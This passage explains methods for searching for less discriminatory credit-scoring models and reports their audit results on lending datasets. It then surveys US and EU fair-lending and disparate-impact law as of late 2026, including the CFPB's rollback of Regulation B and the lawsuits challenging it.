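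Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can give a definite answer for linear models, such as logistic regression with a fixed threshold. It looks for the weights that give

$$\min_w\ \text{gap}(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad W(w)\le W_0,\quad A(w)\le A_0,$$

where $W$ is the wrongful-denial rate, $A$ is the share of would-be defaulters approved, and $W_0$ and $A_0$ are the current model's rates. Limiting both rates rules out a model that shrinks the gap by approving everyone. The solver eliminates whole groups of models at a time and reports the smallest gap found, along with a floor that no linear model can go below. If the two are equal, the lender has proof that no linear model does better on those data.

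The researchers ran 18 audits across three datasets, two model families and three lending scenarios. With up to an hour for each audit, the solver certified its answer in 14. The best-documented success uses data on 10,459 credit applicants from the scoring company FICO. It examines the gap between people with thin credit files and everyone else, and the original model is a logistic regression.

| | Audit data, original | Audit data, alternative | New data, original | New data, alternative |
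|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in wrongful-denial rates | 13.9 points | 3.3 points | 10.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Wrongful-denial rate | 52.3% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 9.6% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

About three-quarters of the improvement remained on new data. Both error rates were lower than the original model's on the audit data but about 1 point higher on new data, so the lender would make slightly more errors than with the original model, which the audit didn't predict.

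The gap shrank on new data in 15 of the 18 audits, but sometimes with serious drawbacks. In one audit of German Credit, the alternative eliminated a 12.3-point gap between men and women on the audit data and wrongly denied nobody. It had probably overfitted, since the audit set had only 200 loans for 56 inputs. On new data, the alternative narrowed the gap from 6.9 points to 4.7 but approved 62% of would-be defaulters, compared with 34% under the original model. A certificate holds only for the data, inputs and type of model in the audit.

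### Searching when outcomes are missing

All these searches need repayment outcomes, which lenders lack for denied applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) therefore estimates the missing outcomes by reject inference, then looks for the model with the smallest disparity among those whose loss stays within a set limit.

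They tested this on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 44.9% of which the bank funded. They measured disparity as the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and others. When the method used estimated outcomes for denied applicants, it found models with smaller disparities than the benchmarks and a similar AUC. When the researchers measured only funded applicants, every model's disparity looked smaller than it was. A lender that audits itself on its existing borrowers could underestimate its disparities in the same way.

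Nobody knows whether the denied applicants would have repaid, so the researchers simulated outcomes for the test with a random forest fitted to a fifth of the applications. Only 2% of funded loans had defaulted, so that fifth contained about 13 defaults. The researchers also assumed that funded and denied applicants with the same recorded data were equally risky, which is doubtful if loan officers used information missing from the data.

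Coston and colleagues calculated the full range of racial disparities among logistic regressions that used only age and prior offences and whose loss was within about 1% of that of COMPAS, the criminal risk tool discussed earlier. The difference between Black and white defendants' average predictions ranged from −0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.19 for COMPAS. Among people who didn't reoffend, every model in the set had a difference of at least 0.04.

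### Disparate-impact law in December 2026

These searches matter in court because a lender can lose a disparate-impact case if it refused a less discriminatory alternative. The plaintiff first has to show a meaningful disparity, which some commentators suggest means an adverse impact ratio below 0.90. The first model in the example has a ratio of 0.894, just below that threshold.

Courts have rarely ruled on less discriminatory alternatives, so how hard a lender must search for them is unsettled. The Department of Housing and Urban Development said in 2020 that an alternative must not impose "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some added cost doesn't rule one out. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues for a duty of reasonable search, because a model is hardly "necessary" if reasonable effort would uncover an equally accurate and fairer one. Industry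 critics object that such a search has no natural end, the problem that Hays and colleagues' stopping rule addresses.

The federal government has since withdrawn much of the pressure on lenders to search for less discriminatory models. The CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act doesn't mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether it covers such claims, though lower courts have accepted them since the 1980s. A plaintiff could still argue that the Act itself allows them, but the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later invalidates the rule.

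On October 29, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. Their lawyers' press release, Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), says they are also challenging two other changes. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The other prohibits certain special purpose credit programs, which lenders use to reach groups that have had less access to credit. The case is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

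The Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for enforcing the Act against lenders that aren't banks, has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported the decision in August.

Mortgage lenders can still be sued for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision interpreted the statute itself, so an agency can't undo it by changing a regulation, and *Algorithmic UDAP* concludes that a change would probably require legislation. With federal agencies pulling back, borrowers, civil-rights groups and states are the most likely to bring these cases.

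States also have laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, and nearly all of these let consumers sue, although seven states exempt most lenders. A practice is typically unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A large gap in approvals that the lender could have avoided might qualify, but this is contested. In 2023, a federal court threw out the CFPB's attempt to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

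The EU AI Act, by contrast, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their developers to check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't require a search for the fairest model. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

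### Where a correction may use race

In the US, corrections that use an applicant's race in the decision are the hardest to defend. Setting a different approval threshold for each racial group, for example, amounts to disparate treatment. Supporters argue that ignoring race leaves known errors in place, such as those caused by noisier credit scores for minority applicants. Opponents reply that these corrections can still deny someone a loan they would have got if they were of another race. Special purpose credit programs gave lenders one lawful way to take group membership into account, but the 2026 rule narrows it.

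Corrections that use race only in training, such as constraints, penalties and distribution matching, are easier to defend because the finished model applies one formula to everyone and does not take an applicant's race as an input. However, the formula can still favour a group through proxies. FairXGBoost's penalty, for example, can lead the model to give two equally risky kinds of application different estimates because of who tends to submit them. A rejected applicant could argue that the developer intended this difference.

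Both sides can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 employment case. The Supreme Court ruled that a city had discriminated when it threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair chance. Training a fairer model before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. Courts have not settled how far this reasoning protects credit models.

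Using race only to test finished models carries the least legal risk, and it is enough for a search among ordinary models. Mortgage lenders already have the necessary race data from their HMDA reporting. Regulation B generally forbids other lenders from asking about race, with an exception for voluntary self-testing. Kumar and colleagues report that lenders rarely use this exception, possibly because they fear creating evidence against themselves.

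Even so, a lender that picks a model for its smaller racial gap is choosing partly because of race. Lenders have a reason to do this under disparate-impact law, and mortgage lenders will still have that reason under the Fair Housing Act even if the Regulation B change survives in court. The lender's position is strongest when the fairer model is at least as accurate on new data, because the lender then also has a business reason to choose it.
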